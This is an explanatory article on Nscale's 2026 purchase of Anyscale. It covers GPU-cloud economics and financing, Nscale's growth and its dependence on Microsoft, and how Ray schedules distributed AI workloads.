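# Nscale's purchase of Anyscale: from renting out GPU capacity to selling a full AI cloud

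## What a GPU cloud sells and how it earns money

On 30 July 2026, Nscale agreed to buy Anyscale. Nscale is a London company that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them. Anyscale is a software company whose founders created Ray, an open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. The companies did not disclose the price. Bloomberg reported a figure of about $1.65 billion, citing one person familiar with the deal. Reuters' *AI cloud provider Nscale to buy software startup Anyscale* (2026) repeated that figure.

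GPUs are processors that do many calculations in parallel. AI companies need them to train models and to run the trained models to produce answers, which is called inference. Nscale, like CoreWeave and Nebius, is a newer company whose main business is renting out GPUs for this work. Such companies are usually called "GPU clouds" or "neoclouds". Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the "hyperscalers", also rent out GPUs, but as one product among hundreds in a general cloud. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* fairly criticizes the neocloud label for grouping companies with very different businesses. These companies differ in how much of the technology they sell and how long they commit each chip to one customer, and the purchase of Anyscale is relevant to both.

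### The layers of an AI cloud

The bottom layer of a GPU cloud is electricity. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. That much power is hard to get from a public grid at short notice, so some companies generate their own. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale buys AI infrastructure optimization startup Anyscale for reported $1.65B* (2026), for example, describes a 2,250-acre Nscale campus in West Virginia with its own miniature power grid. A customer who buys only this layer gets a site with power and has to build everything else.

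The next layer above power is the building and its cooling. Colocation providers supply floor space, electricity and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. Many GPU clouds are themselves colocation customers, because a company without its own data centre must rent space in someone else's.

The next stage is the GPUs and the network between them. Training a large model spreads a single calculation across thousands of GPUs that have to keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Antoine Buteau places the physical difficulty of the business at this stage, in the racks, cabling and cluster network as much as in the power and cooling. A customer who buys at this stage gets "bare metal", meaning whole servers without the provider's software. The customer then installs the system software, divides the machines among its teams, notices when a server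 fails and moves the work elsewhere.

Cluster software does part of that work. The two common programs, Slurm and Kubernetes, are both open source. Slurm comes from supercomputing. A researcher submits a job that requests, say, 64 GPUs for twelve hours, and the job waits in a queue until that many are free. Kubernetes, which engineers at Google created, keeps packaged programs running across a pool of machines and restarts them when they crash, so it suits services that have to answer users around the clock. Either program gives the customer a working pool of machines, but the customer still has to write programs that split a task into pieces, and has to deal with any piece that fails halfway through.

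Orchestration software assigns each piece of work to a machine and a time. Slurm and Kubernetes do this for whole jobs and whole programs, while finer-grained tools such as Ray do it for the pieces inside a program. The difference matters when a program uses both ordinary processors (CPUs) and GPUs. When a robotics company labels an archive of video, for example, CPUs decode the files and GPUs run the labelling model. If the decoding is slow, the GPUs sit idle, even though the cluster software counts them as occupied. A finer-grained tool can assign more CPUs to the decoding and keep the GPUs busy. The customer must still write its program for the tool and, unless somebody else does it, keep the tool running.

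Managed services are at the top, and there the provider does that too. For inference, the customer sends a request and gets an answer without dealing with the machines. For training, the customer provides data, picks a model and a few settings, and receives an adapted model. The customer still has to choose the data, judge whether the adapted model is good, and build a product around it.

Nscale already sold more than raw GPU capacity before it bought Anyscale. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, lists two revenue streams for Nscale, subscriptions to reserved private clusters and pay-as-you-go inference. On the British government's procurement site, Computacenter's *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud* offers public bodies anything from bare metal to a ready-made platform on Nscale's machines. In its announcement, Nscale (2026) presents Anyscale as an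 extension of software it already had and describes itself as "full stack", the industry's term for a company that sells every layer, from power to managed services.

SemiAnalysis reports that the AI laboratories, the largest renters, very often buy bare metal rather than the full stack, because their engineers can tune the lower layers themselves and get more out of each chip. The laboratories also strongly influence the design of the storage and the network. Companies without such engineers have the most use for managed services, but they rent far less.

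### Paying for years or paying by the hour

A GPU cloud can sell its capacity in two ways. It can reserve a block of GPUs for one customer for years, usually under a take-or-pay contract, which requires the customer to pay whether or not it uses the GPUs. Contrary Research describes this as the main way of selling computing power, and the industry calls it "offtake", a term from the energy business. The company can also sell in small amounts, charging by the hour for on-demand GPUs, or by the job or the token (the word fragments that language models read and write) for a managed service.

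SemiAnalysis divides the GPU rental market into rentals of under three months, contracts of three months to about three years, and deals of four or five years. AI laboratories dominate the longest deals. For the shortest rentals, providers rarely change their posted prices, so a change in demand affects the number of GPUs rented before it affects the price.

Who pays for an idle chip depends on how the provider sells its capacity. Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer does. With on-demand rental, the provider earns nothing for the hours that nobody books. If it charges by the token, it also earns nothing while a chip is assigned to a task but waiting for data.

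That waiting is expensive because it lowers utilisation, the share of a chip's available time spent on useful work. If a GPU costs $3.00 an hour to own and run, each useful hour costs $7.50 at 40% utilisation and $3.75 at 80%. These percentages are illustrative, not measured, but the same calculation can be applied to market prices. SemiAnalysis found that a one-year contract for an H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip still in heavy use, cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. At that price, raising utilisation from 40% to 80% would cut a renter's cost per useful hour from $5.88 to $2.94. To save as much by negotiating, the renter would need a price of about $1.18 an hour, well below the October low.

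Better software can be worth a great deal, but the GPU cloud doesn't always benefit from it. If a customer on a take-or-pay contract doubles its utilisation, the customer gets twice the work for the same money and the GPU cloud's revenue doesn't change. The GPU cloud gains directly only if it charges for the software, or if it sells by the job or token and can serve more customers from the same chips.

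### Why lenders like long contracts

GPU clouds buy their chips largely with borrowed money. Loans typically cover 70% to 80% of the equipment's value, according to SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). In the deals it describes, banks want a project's cash in each period to be at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due. A cluster with $100 million of debt payments in a year therefore needs at least $130 million of cash that year.

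If a GPU cloud has a five-year take-or-pay contract from Microsoft, a bank can judge whether its loan will be repaid from the contract and Microsoft's credit rating. Without such a contract, the bank has to predict how fast new chips will push down the rent of old ones and how much AI people will be using in 2030, which most lenders would rather not do. Nishball and colleagues give the example of an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, backed by a commitment from Meta. The fixed-rate part cost 5.9% a year, compared with about 5.0% on Meta's own bonds and about 10% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. In their model of a GPU cloud, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.62% to 10% cuts the pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

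A long contract makes borrowing cheaper, but a customer who commits for years expects a lower rent. In July 2026 Nishball and colleagues put the rent of a GB300 at about $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 fixed for six years. The one-year price will probably fall at each renewal as newer chips arrive, which narrows the gap. Short rentals still did much better in their model, provided that the company could finance the cluster, but it usually can't. According to Contrary Research, a new GPU cloud's buyers want to see the chips installed before they sign, while its lenders want a signed contract before they pay for the chips.

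This serves smaller customers badly. Startups that depend on their next funding round want short contracts, and Nishball and colleagues report that companies selling inference will not sign for more than a year. The few GPU clouds that still offered one-year rentals in mid-2026 sometimes asked customers to pay for the entire contract in advance.

Nvidia has an interest in changing that, because it wants more buyers than a handful of hyperscalers, which also design their own chips. In 2026 it began guaranteeing some GPU clouds a minimum rent, typically for six years, in return for a share of anything they earn above it. In Nishball and colleagues' worked example, the guarantee is $3.68 an hour in the first year and the GPU cloud finds tenants at $6.75. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the GPU cloud keeps $5.52. Lenders can then rely on Nvidia's credit, whoever the GPU cloud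 rents to. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to these lenders, so it has a stake in the market it forecasts, but the terms of the guarantee are clear. A GPU cloud that makes short rentals to many customers, as it would if it sold managed services, needs someone else's guarantee to borrow cheaply.

### Comparable prices and few customers

An H100 is the same chip whoever owns it, and providers all quote its rental price in dollars per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly price indexes for three Nvidia chips, much like those for a commodity. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. In November 2026, the median on-demand price was $5.45 an hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for a group from 2020 to 2023 that includes the H100.

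Comparing list prices has limits, because providers negotiate large contracts privately and don't have to publish the terms. Networks and reliability also differ enough that SemiAnalysis runs a rating system for GPU clouds. But list prices give buyers a common starting point, which makes it hard for a provider to charge much more than its competitors when chips are plentiful. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* cites reports of gross margins of 14% to 16% on GPU rental after labour, power and depreciation, lower than in many retail businesses. Chips have been scarce in 2026, which has eased the pressure on prices. A GPU cloud that expects the shortage to end would want to sell software as well, because software is much harder to compare on price and customers who have built their work around one provider's tools have a reason to stay.

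Because GPU clouds prefer long contracts, most of their revenue can come from a few customers, a condition called customer concentration. Few companies can both fill a 50-megawatt cluster for five years and satisfy a bank. A GPU cloud that sells to them needs only a small sales force, and McKinsey adds that a famous customer gives it credibility with investors. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and about 73% of Nscale's, according to *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At that level of dependence, losing one customer can leave a data center empty, which gives the customer leverage in negotiations.

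Customer concentration can look quite different in signed contracts than in revenue. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* states that no customer made up more than 35% of its revenue contracted but not yet earned at the end of 2025, down from 85% at the start of the year. Microsoft's share of earned revenue can still be 67%, because new contracts take years to turn into revenue.

### Contracted revenue

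Contracted revenue is the total value of a company's signed contracts. The company has yet to deliver most of the services they cover or earn the revenue from them. Companies define the term slightly differently and also call it "backlog" or "total contract value".

Suppose a customer signs in July 2026 for 10,000 GPUs at $4.00 an hour each for five years, and the data centre opens on 1 October 2027. A year has 8,760 hours, so the contract is worth about $350 million a year and $1.75 billion in total. The provider can announce the whole $1.75 billion on the day of signing, but it earns nothing from the contract in 2026 and about $88 million in 2027, and reaches the full yearly amount only in 2028. Meanwhile it has to pay for the building and the chips.

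Construction delays also delay revenue, because take-or-pay contracts bind customers to pay only for capacity that exists. CoreWeave therefore states its backlog as subject to delivery. Backlog can be much larger than revenue even at an established company. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) reported a backlog of $104 billion in August 2026 and quarterly revenue of $2.58 billion.

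Nscale's share prospectus lists $103.4 billion of active and contracted business at the end of August 2026. About $2.6 billion of that was active, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (2026). Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of the total, according to Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). Nscale's revenue for the first half of the year was $140.6 million.

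## 2024 to mid-2026: Nscale builds GPU capacity for a few large customers

Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, an Australian company that ran data centres for cryptocurrency mining. Electricity is the main cost of mining, so Arkon looked for places with cheap power. By 2023 it had sites in Ohio and northern Norway. In December 2023 its co-founder Josh Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*. He planned to triple the company's American capacity to 300 megawatts and to prepare an AI cloud service in the Norwegian data centre.

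Crypto miners had a head start in the AI business. The Next Web's *A crypto miner became Europe’s most valuable AI startup in two years* points out that they already had large electricity supplies and knew how to run buildings full of hot, tightly packed computers. They could also earn much more per megawatt from AI than from Bitcoin. But Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation, so miners had to buy GPUs before they could rent out AI capacity.

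Payne registered Nscale in Britain in May 2024. At launch, Nscale offered chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, at a single hydroelectric site in Glomfjord, Norway, according to its announcement in Digitalisation World, *Nscale launches its sustainable high-performance GPU cloud*. All of Nscale's later large contracts were for Nvidia chips. Arkon tried to list on the Amsterdam stock exchange by merging with a shell company, but gave up in November 2024. Rijo reports that a reorganization in May 2026 put Nscale and Arkon under one parent company.

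In January 2025 the British government called Nscale, then eight months old, "one of the UK's leading AI companies", and Nscale announced plans to invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years. Computer Weekly questioned the government's "home-grown" label because most of the directors lived abroad and most of the working infrastructure was in Norway. Nscale was still very small, with revenue of $19.1 million in 2024 and $33.0 million in 2025, according to Rijo. In 2025 it spent $45.6 million on providing its services, excluding equipment depreciation.

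### The funding rounds

Nscale first raised money in December 2023, with a $30 million seed round while it was still part of Arkon. It raised a $155 million Series A in December 2024. Caproasia lists Sandton Capital Partners, Kestrel 0x1, Blue Sky Capital Managers and Florence Capital among Nscale's shareholders, along with the larger investors that came later.

The Series B round of September 2025 was seven times as large, at $1.1 billion. Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, led the round. Nscale (2025) also listed Nvidia, Dell, Nokia, Fidelity, Blue Owl and Point72 among the investors. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker would put in $285 million in cash and land for a 9.3% stake, which implies a valuation of about $3.1 billion for Nscale.

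Later in 2025 Nscale raised another $433 million through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity". Under a SAFE, investors pay immediately and receive shares at the next round, when the company and its new investors agree on a price. Aker and 8090 Industries, an American investment firm, led that round, the Series C, in March 2026. Dell, Nokia, Nvidia and Point72 invested again, and Citadel, Jane Street and Lenovo joined them. Nscale (2026) announced that the round raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion.

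The $2 billion included the $433 million from the SAFE, so the new money came to about $1.57 billion. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* put the total raised in just over a year at just over $4.9 billion. One can reach that figure by counting the SAFE twice and adding a $1.4 billion loan. From the seed round to the Series C, Nscale raised about $3.3 billion by selling shares.

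The valuation had risen almost fivefold in under six months, to more than 400 times 2025 revenue. Investors were paying for contracts that Nscale had signed but not yet fulfilled. Documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for the fundraising, seen by The Information, forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. Actual revenue for the first half of 2026 was less than a tenth of the full-year forecast. 8090 Industries was already telling prospective investors that Nscale could go public by September.

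Nscale also arranged a $1.4 billion loan in February 2026, which it could draw in stages as it bought GPUs. The GPUs themselves were the security. Nscale (2026) named the investment firms PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx as the lead lenders. Another $790 million went to the data centre in Narvik, in northern Norway.

Several shareholders also do business with Nscale. Nvidia supplies its chips, Dell its servers and Nokia its network equipment. Blue Owl is also a lender, and Aker was Nscale's partner in Narvik. Nvidia is the most involved. It invested £500 million, which Caproasia dates to September 2025 and The Next Web places in the Series C. It also backs about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, according to 李, in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. Some of what Nvidia invests comes back to it as orders for chips, so its investment is weaker evidence of Nscale's prospects than investment from Citadel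 or Fidelity, which have no hardware to sell. Microsoft, the largest customer, appears in neither list of investors.

### Stargate Norway and the Microsoft contracts

Nscale's first very large project was Stargate Norway, a data centre in Narvik that it announced with Aker and OpenAI in July 2025. "Stargate" is OpenAI's name for its biggest data-centre projects. The site was to hold 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. Nscale and Aker each owned half of the venture, and OpenAI was to be the first customer, according to Sacra's *Stargate Norway gives Nscale credibility*. The first phase was to draw 20 megawatts and cost about $1 billion.

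Two months later, Microsoft agreed to pay $6.2 billion over five years for capacity in Narvik, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale raises $1.1B round backed by Nvidia* (2025). In the same month, Microsoft and Nscale announced what they described as Britain's largest AI supercomputer, in Loughton, near London.

On 15 October 2025, Nscale (2025) announced an expanded agreement with Microsoft for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at sites in Narvik, Loughton, Sines (Portugal) and Barstow (Texas). Szkutak (2025) reported in *Nscale inks massive AI infrastructure deal with Microsoft* that 104,000 of the chips, about half, were for the Texas site and 12,600 for Portugal.

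Nscale did not publish a price for the October agreement, and press reports differed widely. SiliconANGLE's *Nscale inks 200,000-GPU data center contract with Microsoft* (2025) repeated a figure of up to $24 billion from CNBC and the Financial Times, while the headline of European Business Magazine's *Nscale Strikes $14 Billion Microsoft Deal as It Pushes Toward an IPO* gave $14 billion. The Narvik contract allows a rough check. Nscale had set aside 52,000 GPUs there for Microsoft, according to Sacra, so $6.2 billion over five years comes to about $2.72 per GPU-hour. If the October agreement also ran for five years, $24 billion for 200,000 GPUs would be almost the same, at $2.74. At $14 billion, the rate would be only $1.60, so that figure would make more sense for the Texas chips alone, at $3.07.

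These prices look low compared with the roughly $4.00 an hour that SemiAnalysis gave for a six-year GB300 contract in July 2026. The comparison is rough because the contracts may cover different services. But a company that fixed its rents in autumn 2025 gained little from the later shortage, except on chips it had not yet promised to customers.

In April 2026 OpenAI withdrew from the Stargate projects in Norway and Britain. It blamed the British decision on electricity prices four times as high as in the United States and on unsettled copyright rules, The Next Web reported. Google planned to take OpenAI's place in Britain, according to 李. In Norway, Microsoft replaced OpenAI. Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin GPUs in Narvik in 2027. Nscale had quickly found a new tenant with excellent credit, but it had lost one of its few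 other large customers.

Nscale then agreed in May 2026 to provide Microsoft with more than 66,000 Rubin GPUs in Portugal from late 2027. It also agreed to invest €695 million in the Sines site. Of this, €465 million was for a second building of 200 megawatts and the rest was for shared infrastructure.

### How much depended on Microsoft

The GPUs that Nscale had promised to Microsoft by the end of May 2026 add up as follows.

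| Site | Chip named in the announcement | GPUs for Microsoft | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | GB300 | 52,000 | September 2025 |
| Loughton, England | GB300 | 23,000 | September 2025 |
| Barstow, Texas | GB300 | 104,000 | October 2025 |
| Sines, Portugal | GB300 | 12,600 | October 2025 |
| Narvik, Norway | Rubin | 30,000 | April 2026 |
| Sines, Portugal | Rubin | 66,000 | May 2026 |
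| **Total** | | **287,600** | |

In early August 2026, The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* reported that Nscale had nearly 289,000 GPUs running or under contract. Microsoft clearly accounted for most of them, though its share can't have been quite as high as the two totals suggest, because Nscale had some other customers and the announcements give rounded numbers. The Next Web also counted 194,000 Rubin GPUs, about twice as many as the table shows, probably because Nscale and Microsoft had switched much of the Texas order to the newer chip.

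Microsoft also appears to account for most of the value of Nscale's contracts. Its contracts were worth about $43.8 billion and ran until 2033, according to 金融界. Nscale's contracts totalled about $51 billion at the start of August, which would make Microsoft's share roughly 86%. The Microsoft figure comes from the September prospectus, so the share was lower if that figure includes contracts signed during August.

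Past revenue was somewhat less concentrated. Microsoft supplied 73% of it in 2025, and the largest customer in the first half of 2026, which is not named in the prospectus, supplied 52%. Revenue in those six months came from the roughly 25,000 GPUs already running, but nearly all of the chips still to come were for Microsoft. Without new customers, Nscale would have become more dependent on Microsoft as it finished more buildings.

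Microsoft rented from Nscale because it was short of computing capacity, and Nscale could buy the chips, install them and run the buildings sooner than Microsoft could do it all itself. Microsoft then sold the capacity to its own cloud customers under its own name. The arrangement suited both companies while chips and power were scarce, but it left Nscale with no direct relationship with the people who used its machines. The Next Web argues that companies like Nscale become unnecessary if the hyperscalers ever build enough capacity for themselves. Contracts that run to 2033 would delay that outcome for years if Nscale delivers on time.

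Nscale risked delivering capacity late. Its Loughton site was due to open at the end of 2026, but Nscale had to wait for a 90-megawatt grid connection and look for other sources of power (Data Centre Review, *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*). By the summer, it was aiming to open the site in 2027. In October 2026, Microsoft reportedly pulled out of the site (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*).

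### Kontena and the Monarch campus

Nscale made two notable purchases before Anyscale, both meant to get capacity running sooner. The first, in July 2024, was Kontena, a maker of modular data centres, which are prefabricated units equipped in a factory and delivered by truck. According to Computer Weekly, the wait for such units is a matter of months, compared with two to three years for a conventional building. Nscale used modular units at Glomfjord and planned to combine them with permanent buildings at Loughton.

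In its second purchase, in March 2026, Nscale agreed to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), which was developing the Monarch campus in Mason County, West Virginia, with a private grid that will run on natural gas. Nscale (2026) expected the campus to have two gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028 and about eight by 2031. Large gas turbines have waiting lists of several years, so Nscale planned to link roughly 1,000 smaller Caterpillar generators, of a kind already used on oil rigs, into one power station. Some neighbours have complained about possible noise, air and light pollution, but a 2025 state law gives local authorities almost no say over such projects.

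AIPCorp was seven weeks old when Nscale agreed to buy it. According to The Information, it came out of a merger between 8090 Industries and Fidelis New Energy, which had spent three years developing the site. 8090 Industries had just co-led Nscale's Series C, so it was both an investor in Nscale and a backer of AIPCorp. That gave other shareholders good reason to ask how Nscale had arrived at the price, though it doesn't show that Nscale paid too much.

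On the day of the purchase, Nscale (2026) announced a letter of intent with Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts of computing capacity at Monarch, starting in late 2027. A letter of intent sets out a proposed deal but normally doesn't commit either company to it. This one never became the campus's main contract. Anthropic signed for capacity at Monarch in August 2026.

The campus would also need far more money than Nscale had. The Information estimated that one gigawatt of Nvidia servers costs more than $50 billion, about the same rate as the $1 billion Nscale and Aker had budgeted for their first 20 megawatts in Narvik. At that rate, eight gigawatts would cost at least $400 billion, more than 100 times what Nscale had raised from shareholders. The Information called Nscale the riskiest company in AI that week, ahead of CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank. Nidhi Chappell, who ran AI infrastructure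 at Microsoft before becoming Nscale's president of AI infrastructure, answered that the company had "the experience and the recipe to scale".

### Sites that Nscale owned, shared and leased

At its launch, Nscale said that it owned and operated everything from the data centre to the computing cluster, which was a reasonable description when Glomfjord was its only site. Since 2025, its press releases have used the phrase "owned and colocated" for its data centres. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counted five working facilities in the company's prospectus, four of them colocation sites, with about 25,000 GPUs across the five. Sacra still describes Nscale as a company that builds its own data centres "rather than leasing capacity", which is no longer accurate.

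Nscale had one site to itself, Glomfjord, which had 30 megawatts and room for 60. Its colocation sites included Sines, where the first 12,600 GPUs for Microsoft needed about 20 megawatts and were cooled with seawater, and Keflavik in Iceland, with around 4,600 GPUs and 15 megawatts. (Deutscher gives the country as Ireland, not Iceland.) In March 2026, Computer Weekly also listed rented space at two more places in Norway and at one each in Slough, Iceland and North Carolina.

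Renting space let Nscale start earning before it had finished any large building of its own, but the landlord takes part of the income and controls the power supply and the room for expansion. The arrangement at Sines falls between renting and owning, because Nscale is putting hundreds of millions of euros into a building on a campus that belongs to a developer called Start Campus.

Nscale planned to own more of its capacity. Narvik was to provide 230 megawatts, and in March 2026 Aker exchanged its half of the venture for a larger shareholding in Nscale, which left Nscale in sole charge. Nscale had also bought the Loughton site and was buying Monarch. It was leasing the 234-megawatt Texas data centre, the largest of the Microsoft projects, where the first chips were due in the third quarter of 2027. Nscale hoped to expand that site to 1.2 gigawatts.

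Very little of this was running by the summer of 2026. The five working sites together had a capacity of 55 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026). In its March announcement about Monarch, Nscale had claimed a "current capacity of over 1GW", roughly 20 times as much. The larger figure makes sense only if it includes sites that Nscale had not yet built. Fewer than one in eleven of the GPUs in the August total were in operation. Nscale then sped up, and by mid-November it had seven sites and 50,000 GPUs.

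### What its software could do

Nscale had sold some software from the beginning. Customers who reserved a private cluster could get the servers as bare metal or with Kubernetes already installed. The pay-as-you-go inference service was "serverless", meaning customers didn't have to reserve a GPU. They could manage their work from a web page or the command line.

In 2025 Nscale added tools for developers. In June it began to offer a studio from the software company Lightning AI, where developers can write and test AI programs in a web browser. In August it introduced fine-tuning, which is training an existing model a little further on the customer's own data. In its Series B announcement in September, Nscale promised more inference tools, an "AI Studio" and "robust orchestration tools", but didn't explain what the orchestration tools would do. Computacenter called the Nscale cloud "an evolving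 platform" in the British government's catalogue.

These products can't have earned much. Microsoft didn't need the software, since it runs its own cloud. If Microsoft supplied 73% of Nscale's $33.0 million in revenue in 2025, all the other customers together paid about $9 million, including what they paid for plain GPU capacity.

The private clusters and the finished services left a gap for AI teams without Microsoft's engineers. Suppose a team has written a program that cleans millions of documents on CPUs, passes them through its own model on GPUs and uses the results to train a second model. The inference service would answer requests to a model, and the fine-tuning service would adapt one, but neither would run the whole program. A private cluster could, but the team would have to coordinate the machines itself, or install Ray and employ engineers to keep it running.

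## 2016 to mid-2026: Ray and the business Anyscale built on it

Around 2016, Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz, who helped write Ray, were graduate students in AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and wanted to run their algorithms on many machines at once. They spent most of their time building infrastructure, according to *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025).

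Their subject was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a reward or doesn't, and gradually adjusts its "policy", its rule for choosing actions. This takes three kinds of computing in a tight loop. The current policy chooses actions (serving), a simulator works out the result of each action (simulation), and a training step improves the policy. *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the software, pointed out that simulating a chess move takes a few milliseconds, while a realistic simulation for a self-driving car can take minutes.

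The tools of the time handled only parts of this loop. Spark, an older product of the same Berkeley lab, applies one step to every piece of a large dataset and waits for all the pieces to finish before starting the next. That works well when the pieces take about equally long, but simulation times vary, so most machines would finish early and wait for the slowest. Other programs could train a model but not run simulations, and moving data between several specialized programs took too long. Research teams, including the one behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, therefore wrote their own systems for each project. The Berkeley group first tried adding a library to Spark, found it too rigid and too slow for small tasks, and started again.

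### How Ray runs a program

A Ray program is an ordinary Python program with some functions marked as "remote". Calling one of them creates a task, which Ray can run on any machine in the cluster. The call immediately returns a reference to the eventual result, known as a "future". The program can pass this reference to a second function, which Ray will start once the first result exists. The program can also ask for whichever results are ready first and use them while slower tasks continue, which Spark's step-by-step method did not allow.

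Ray tracks which task needs which result as the program runs, so the programmer doesn't have to plan the whole computation in advance. A result can lead to new tasks that the programmer could not have predicted.

Tasks keep nothing in memory between calls, so a task that uses a large AI model would have to load it onto a GPU every time, which would take longer than using it. Ray therefore also has actors, which are processes that stay running and keep their data. An actor can load a model once and then answer thousands of calls, one after another. But an actor stays on the machine where it started, while Ray can send a task to any machine that is free or already has the data. The programmer states what hardware each task or actor requires, such as one CPU core or one GPU.

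Ray puts results in an object store, an area of memory on each machine that all of the machine's processes can read. Two processes on one machine can use the same large array without copying it. If a task on another machine needs the array, Ray copies it over the network. No process can change an object once it exists, so all copies stay identical.

The scheduler decides where each task runs. In the original design, a new task went first to a scheduler on the machine that created it, and usually ran there. If the machine was overloaded or lacked a GPU, the task went to a global scheduler, which estimated the wait on every suitable machine. The estimate was the number of tasks in the queue times their average length, plus the time to copy the inputs. Suppose one machine already holds a task's one-gigabyte input but has ten 0.2-second tasks waiting, so the new task would wait two seconds. A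 second machine is idle and can fetch the input in half a second, at two gigabytes a second, so Ray would pick the second machine.

When a machine fails, the results in its memory are lost. Ray keeps a record, called the lineage, of the function and inputs that produced each result, so it can run the function again. If the inputs are also lost, it recomputes them first. This works only if the function always returns the same result for the same inputs. Actors are harder to recover because their state depends on all the earlier calls. Ray can repeat those calls, or the programmer can save the actor's state at intervals so that Ray repeats only the calls since the last save. In one test, Moritz and colleagues shut down two of ten machines, and using saved states cut the repeated calls from 10,000 to 500.

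### The original measurements

In the paper's best-known test, Ray ran more than a million tasks a second on 60 machines and 1.8 million on 100. The tasks were empty, so the test measured only how quickly Ray could hand out work. That speed matters when a task lasts a few milliseconds. Moritz and colleagues cited a maximum of 3,000 tasks a second on 512 CPU cores for Dask, a similar Python program.

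A more realistic test ran simulations of different lengths on 256 CPUs. A conventional program that waited for each round to finish completed 2.16 million simulation steps a second, while a Ray program that collected each result as soon as it was ready completed 4.03 million. In another test, the researchers used 8,192 cores to teach a simulated humanoid to move. Ray took a median of 3.7 minutes, compared with ten minutes for the best published result, and the special-purpose program behind that result failed at 2,048 cores. To make a first parallel version of the single-machine program, the researchers changed seven lines of code.

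These were the developers' own tests, on hardware that is now old, and Ray has changed a lot since. In 2017 its developers warned that it was no substitute for Spark or for dedicated serving software, but it now competes with both. Later versions also moved much of the record-keeping from a central store to the processes that submit the tasks. Ray once had about 40,000 lines of code in total, while its data-processing library alone had about 90,000 in 2025. More recently, according to Anyscale, outside engineers have helped improve Ray's support for the newest GPUs and Google's TPU chips, and make the scheduler account for how machines are connected.

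### Adding CPUs to keep a GPU busy

The most important part of Ray's design for Anyscale's later business was probably that programmers could specify what hardware each task needs. Suppose a GPU can label 100 video clips a second, and each CPU core can decode ten. A machine with one GPU and four cores decodes 40 clips a second, so the GPU is busy 40% of the time. Ten cores would keep the GPU fully busy, and adding more would not increase the number of clips labeled.

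Buying a second machine of the same kind would double the output to 80 clips a second, but the company would be paying for two GPUs that are each 40% busy. With Ray, it can instead add a cheap machine with six cores and no GPU. The labelling actor requires a GPU, so it stays where it is. The decoding tasks require only one core each, so Ray sends some of them to the new machine and brings the decoded clips back through the object store. If the next videos are sharper and each core can decode only five clips a second, the company needs 20 cores, but still only one GPU.

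The shortage of CPU cores is common. Anyscale's *Architecting multimodal data pipelines that scale with Ray* puts CPU work at up to 65% of the time for one pass through the data when a job involves video or similar material. Anyscale sells a remedy for the shortage, so this maximum presumably comes from an unfavourable case, but researchers have measured the same effect.

In *The Streaming Batch Model for Efficient and Fault-Tolerant Heterogeneous Execution*, Luan, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a video classification model on a machine with one GPU and four virtual CPU cores. It processed 6.2 videos a second, about 27% of what the GPU could handle. Adding a machine with eight cores and no GPU raised output to 21.7 videos a second, or 94% of the GPU's maximum. The two machines together cost more per hour, but the job finished so much sooner that it cost 60% less.

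The experiment used Ray Data, Ray's library for data processing. It divides a dataset into pieces, by default of about 128 megabytes, and a central scheduler sends each piece through the stages separately. Spark, an older system, would decode all the videos before labelling any, and would have to store the decoded video in the meantime. A ten-megabyte file can grow to 20 gigabytes when decoded. Flink, also an older system, runs the stages at the same time but fixes the number of workers for each stage at the start, whereas Ray Data can reassign cores during the job. In a test where the later videos had higher resolution, reassigning cores gave 28% more output than a fixed division.

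Luan and colleagues report three to eight times the throughput of older systems such as Spark and Flink, but some of that gap has little to do with Ray Data's design. On an image-generation task, Flink's throughput was 70% lower than Ray Data's, largely because Flink had to convert images between Python and Java. Ray Data ran just as fast when the researchers turned off its automatic adjustment and set the number of workers by hand, so for a steady workload the automatic scheduler mainly saves engineers from having to find the right settings. Ten of the 14 authors have worked at Anyscale, so I would put more weight on the comparisons between versions of Ray Data, which don't depend on how well the researchers configured a competitor's software.

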